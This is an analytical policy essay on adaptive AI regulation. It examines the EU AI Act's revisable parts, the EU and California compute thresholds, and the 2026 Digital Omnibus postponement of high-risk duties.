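Trial and error works only if people can notice and correct errors in time. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* warns, much as Collingridge did, that a proper understanding of AI systems may come too late for effective intervention. For example, once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take back the copies others have made. If a regulator discovers a dangerous ability a month later, revising the rules will not help much with that model.

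The best reply is that a provisional rule can also be strict. A government could forbid publication for a year and relax the ban as test results come in, much as biologists did with recombinant DNA. Lifting a ban is usually easier than recalling a product. But a ban delays benefits, and it may target the wrong thing. Xavier calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Early action can entrench weak or badly designed measures, while waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

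Sorting uses by how easily they can be reversed makes the dilemma more manageable. A tax office that uses AI to draft letters can reasonably learn from its mistakes, because it can send a corrected letter. A court should demand much stronger evidence before it relies on AI to decide whom to detain, because nobody can give back months wrongly spent in jail. A use can also become harder to reverse during a trial period. If the tax office dismisses its clerks in the first year, it will struggle to switch the system off in the third, so each review should check whether stopping is still practical.

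Triggers are less reliable here because they depend on a warning sign that comes before the harm. They suit problems that build up gradually, such as fraud, better than sudden disasters. Xavier reports that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and serious scams and fraud are, even though they are already happening.

How early regulators can act also depends on what they accept as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. Regulators who accept the same range of evidence can act on a convincing simulation instead of waiting for documented injuries, by which time it is too late to prevent the worst harms.

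*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* recommends that policymakers have the capacity and resources to act early and, if necessary, on a larger scale. They need legal powers and trained staff in place before an emergency, and letting either lapse every two years would be unwise. For irreversible harms, then, policymakers should probably have a lasting power to impose precautions but keep the details of those precautions more tentative.

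### How far AI resembles earlier technologies

Most of these arguments draw on experience with other technologies, but Ulnicane and colleagues found disagreement in policy documents about whether that is legitimate. A 2016 US government plan described the risks of AI as similar to those of most transformative technologies. A study for the European Parliament that year argued that AI would break with the past too sharply for even the internet or mobile phones to serve as a starting point.

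The comparison holds for the basic problem that Collingridge described, but it is weaker in other respects.

One difficulty is that AI develops faster than the life sciences products that Lyall and Tait studied. A review every two or three years would keep up with those products, but a two-year review of an AI model might finish after people have stopped using it. Fast development also helps regulators by producing new evidence more often. Reuel and Undheim observe that nuclear technology was stable for a long time, while biotechnology and its regulation have changed constantly for forty years, which makes biotechnology the more useful precedent for AI.

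AI also has a wider range of uses. The European rules on advanced therapies covered one family of medical products, and officials still misjudged how the rules would work for living cells. The same AI model can help a doctor, a bank and a school. Reuel and Undheim distinguish effects that arise only in a particular setting from those that run across many sectors, and recommend specialists in each agency as well as a central AI officer. Testing a model in a hospital may reveal little about its use in a bank, but if the developer changes the model, both the hospital and the bank may have to repeat their tests.

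The concentration of expertise in companies probably puts the greatest strain on tentative governance. Drug companies know more about their products than regulators do, but they have to hand over test results before they can sell a medicine. Where AI companies face no such requirement, a regulator may not have enough information to revise its rules. According to Schiff, the large firms hold the trade secrets, the details of data and model design, and the money to hire the best people.

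*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, contrasts AI's development with the internet's. Private firms rushed onto the internet in the 1990s, but its basic protocols came from publicly designed frameworks, which left governments with some influence over how it worked. A few private laboratories, by contrast, developed the most advanced language models on their own frameworks. In nanotechnology, the US Congress could require social research alongside the technical work because it was paying for both, but a government that wants the same from a private AI laboratory has to pass a law or offer something in return.

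## AI laws written to be revised, and how they have changed

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, binds private laboratories, and lawmakers wrote it so that officials could change some parts later without redoing the whole law. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) calls these parts flexible, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) calls them adaptive. Neither paper uses the term tentative governance, so applying it to the Act is an interpretation, though a fairly natural one.

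### What can move in the EU AI Act

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on a new law to change the bans, the main duties, the maximum fines or the dates on which each part starts to apply.

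The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change some other parts of the Act by delegated act. It consults experts, drafts the change and notifies Parliament and the Council. The change becomes law unless either of them objects within three months, or within six if one of them asks for more time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, sets out the current terms. The Commission has most of these powers for five years from August 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either institution can withdraw them at any time.

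| Part of the Act | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses, within eight areas | Commission | Delegated act |
| Compute threshold for general-purpose models | Commission | Delegated act |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies | New or revised standard |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Commission's AI Office, with developers and outside experts | New draft, which the Commission assesses |
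| Bans, main duties and start dates | Parliament and Council | New law |

The list of high-risk uses is probably the most important of the parts that can be revised. The Commission can add a use if it belongs to one of eight areas, such as education, employment or border control, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed, but it can't add a ninth area this way. A developer whose product is added to the list has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data and keep technical documentation, and can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover if it doesn't.

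The European Commission has to consider every year whether the EU AI Act's bans and list of high-risk uses need changing. Wider evaluations are due by August 2028 and August 2029, and every four years after each date. To change the rules, the Commission still has to follow a review with a delegated act or a proposal for a new law.

The Act states many duties in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing most of these standards. Developers don't have to follow them, but those who do are presumed to comply with the duties the standards cover. The standards bodies can later revise a testing method without anyone amending the Act.

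The code of practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models but has less legal force. If the Commission has judged the code adequate, developers can use it to show that they comply, but following it does not give them a presumption of compliance. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which makes the code a softer measure than lawmakers first planned.

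Regulatory sandboxes are the part of the Act closest to Kuhlmann and colleagues' "probing and learning". In a sandbox, a developer and a national authority agree on a plan to test a new system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running, or share one with other states, by August 2027. However, what officials learn there does not automatically change any rules.

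### What the flexibility costs

Larsson and colleagues accept that a law on AI needs some flexibility, but they think the Act's flexibility reduces legal certainty. They draw on the legal sociologist Vilhelm Aubert, who counted securing people's expectations among the five main tasks of law. They worked from a leaked draft in January 2024, but the powers they criticise are also in the final Act.

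Their first worry is that a developer whose product is not on the high-risk list this year cannot be sure it will stay off the list next year. Complying late can also be very difficult. Suppose a firm trains software to price home insurance. The list covers life and health insurance but not home insurance, so the firm keeps few records of where its training data came from. If the Commission adds home insurance two years later, the firm may be unable to reconstruct those records. A year's notice would not help much, and the firm might have to rebuild the product.

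The Commission can also decide that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", even if it is below the compute threshold. The developer then has new duties for a model it has already built. Larsson and colleagues say that at worst this comes close to retroactive law-making.

Another objection is constitutional. The EU treaties let the Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the definition of high-risk AI seems essential to a law about the risks of AI. Larsson and colleagues think the EU's Court of Justice is unlikely to annul the Act for this reason, but the court has not ruled on whether lawmakers gave the Commission too much power over the Act's scope.

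Larsson and colleagues also object that unelected people make these later decisions. Commission officials amend the lists, and private organisations dominated by industry write the standards, through procedures that consumer groups, trade unions and small firms find hard to follow. This adds to the danger of capture, because a firm that failed to persuade Parliament can try again in a technical committee.

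The paper analyzes legal texts and doesn't study how firms responded, so it shows where the uncertainty comes from but not how much it costs. Parliament and the Council can veto changes to the high-risk list, which makes sudden changes less likely, but they can't veto the Commission's designation of a single model.

### Rules that last because they are vague

One reply is that detailed rules are not very predictable either, because lawmakers have to keep replacing them. Larsson and colleagues themselves mention the Swedish Contracts Act of 1915, which still works after a century of change in technology and business. Its broad terms have let courts decide what counts as reasonable conduct in situations its drafters could not have foreseen.

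In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can fully predict how complex systems will behave, so rules that try to cover every contingency will leave gaps. They point out that the AI Act doesn't specify what information should lead the Commission to add or remove a high-risk use. They think this may be an advantage, because regulators can respond to dangers that nobody listed.

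Firms can predict Xavier's automatic triggers more easily than a regulator's discretionary decisions, but the triggers work only for dangers that somebody foresaw. A regulator could use both, with triggers for known problems and discretion for the rest.

The Swedish example also offers only limited support for the AI Act. Courts interpret a vague word gradually and publish their reasons, so lawyers can learn from earlier cases what to expect, but the AI Act has few such cases so far. Larsson and colleagues describe the Act as mostly detailed and prescriptive, with some open-ended parts that the Commission and the standards bodies will fill in. It therefore has less of the durability that broad principles provide.

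Kolt and colleagues also compared how four prominent AI frameworks can change. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is a voluntary "living document" that the institute reviews regularly. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are binding but officially interim, and Kolt and colleagues expected a broader law to supersede them. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 gave federal agencies broad discretion, and a president could modify or revoke it at any time. Kolt and colleagues expected the EU AI Act to be difficult to amend as a whole, which makes the parts that are easier to change important.

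### Two compute thresholds

Lawmakers like compute thresholds partly because developers can estimate in advance how much computation they will use to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can try to rebut the presumption.

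California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the most advanced models and sets a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number used in the 2023 executive order. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. California's definition doesn't let regulators designate smaller models, as the Commission can.

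The two laws also count computation slightly differently. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The EU adds computation used to generate artificial training data.

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be at three times the EU threshold but only 30% of California's, so its developer would have extra duties in Europe and none under SB 53 for that model. If better methods halved the computation needed for the same abilities every eight months, a rival could match the model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations after eight months and 7.5 × 10²⁴ after sixteen. At sixteen months, the rival's model would fall below the EU threshold despite being just as capable.

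The Commission could lower the threshold by delegated act. If it started work when the first model came out, took ten months to draft the change and then waited the full six months for objections, the new threshold would take effect in month sixteen. That would be just in time to cover the rival's model, but the threshold would already need lowering again for the next one. A lower threshold would also cover older, weaker models that developers had trained inefficiently. The Commission could instead designate the rival's model individually, but this would reduce legal certainty, as Larsson and colleagues describe.

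Updating California's threshold requires a new state law. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must prefer definitions that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. This process is more predictable than the European procedure, but a recommendation made in January would usually take at least a year to become law.

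For a long time the tenfold gap between the thresholds looked temporary. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer would go from the lower threshold, 10²⁵, to the higher one, 10²⁶, in about a year and a half.

But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes training after the first stage.

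Most of these models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though it may cover some larger ones. This assumes that Anthropic counted computation as the statute requires, including the original training of any older model it built on. Kaplan's statement does not show that any Claude model falls outside the EU rules, because the European threshold is only 10²⁵ operations and the Commission can designate models below it. The disclosure is a good reason for California to reconsider its threshold.

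Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might age better than a count of operations. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this loss. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but it does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kolt and colleagues note that loss improves quite predictably with scale, while specific abilities can appear suddenly, so regulators could not tell from a limit on loss which dangerous abilities to expect.

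### The Digital Omnibus

The National Law Review describes the Digital Omnibus on AI as the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. These dates are among the fixed parts of the Act, so the Commission had to propose a new law rather than use the Act's flexible mechanisms.

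The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when the technical standards were ready. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, they would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

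Parliament and the Council dropped this condition and adopted the latest possible dates as fixed deadlines. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It postponed that deadline by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI built into products.

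The Commission's version was more tentative, but lawmakers chose a fixed date instead to give firms legal certainty. Firms will not have to comply sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between postponing the duties again and enforcing them when firms don't know how to meet them. Firms that prepared on time for the old date of August 2026 also have some reason to feel that it gave them little certainty.

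The delay will have effects beyond 2028, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A firm that first sells a recruitment program in November 2026 can now keep selling the same version after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original dates, it would have had to meet them from the first sale. The exemption matters less for software that developers redesign often, and systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

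The postponement also weakens the Act's reviews. The records that developers must keep on high-risk systems were supposed to be a source of evidence for regulators. The first wide evaluation is due on 2 August 2028. By then, the duties will have applied to stand-alone systems for only eight months, and they will start to apply to AI built into products that same day.

The Omnibus also tightened some rules and loosened others. Lawmakers banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to conditions on what developers intended and which safeguards they provided. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers relaxed the duty to train staff in AI, so employers must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. They also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and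 into the EU's machinery rules, and gave the Commission the power to limit some high-risk duties by delegated act where other product laws protect people equally well.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later start date doesn't change those demands. People affected by these systems could make the opposite complaint, since a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027 will not have the protection that lawmakers had promised for that year.

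### Why the rules changed

A revisable law is supposed to change because people have learned something from applying it. The high-risk duties were postponed before they had ever applied, so nobody could have learned from their effects.

The best example of learning from a rule already in force is the change to the duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025. The European Union justified the change with the experience of those affected and with data on the burden for smaller firms. Much of this evidence about the burden of complying seems to have come from the organisations that had to comply. In its stated reasons, the EU did not address whether the duty had improved anyone's understanding of AI.

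Lawmakers learned about the problem of sexual images from events outside the Act. Agence Europe links the new ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The Act already required the Commission to keep the list of bans under review, so adding this ban was close to how a revisable law is meant to work, although it still needed a full legislative process.

The best-documented reason for the postponement is that the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. The amending law cites both problems, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also describes the postponement as a way to let standards and guidance arrive first. This explanation is believable, but it also suits politicians who wanted lighter rules anyway.

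In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law amending the AI Act "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The Council traces the wider simplification programme to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on reports about Europe's economy, including one by Mario Draghi on competitiveness. In November 2024 they called for a "simplification revolution". At that point the AI Act had been in force for about three months, and none of its bans or duties applied yet.

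Political pressure therefore helps to explain why the Omnibus relaxed other rules as well as postponing the high-risk duties. The evidence that industry caused the delay is weaker. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) shows that banks were pleased with the delay, but they would have been pleased whatever its cause.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government and gave many agencies tasks. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. In its 2024 election platform, the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order, so the change of government explains the revocation much better than anything officials had learned from the order.

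Kolt and colleagues list the president's power to modify or revoke the order among its adaptation mechanisms, which formally it was. But a power to revise a rule in response to evidence can usually also be used to scrap it for any other reason. One president could end the order alone, whereas the Omnibus took eight months, needed Parliament and the Council to agree, and left most of the AI Act in place.
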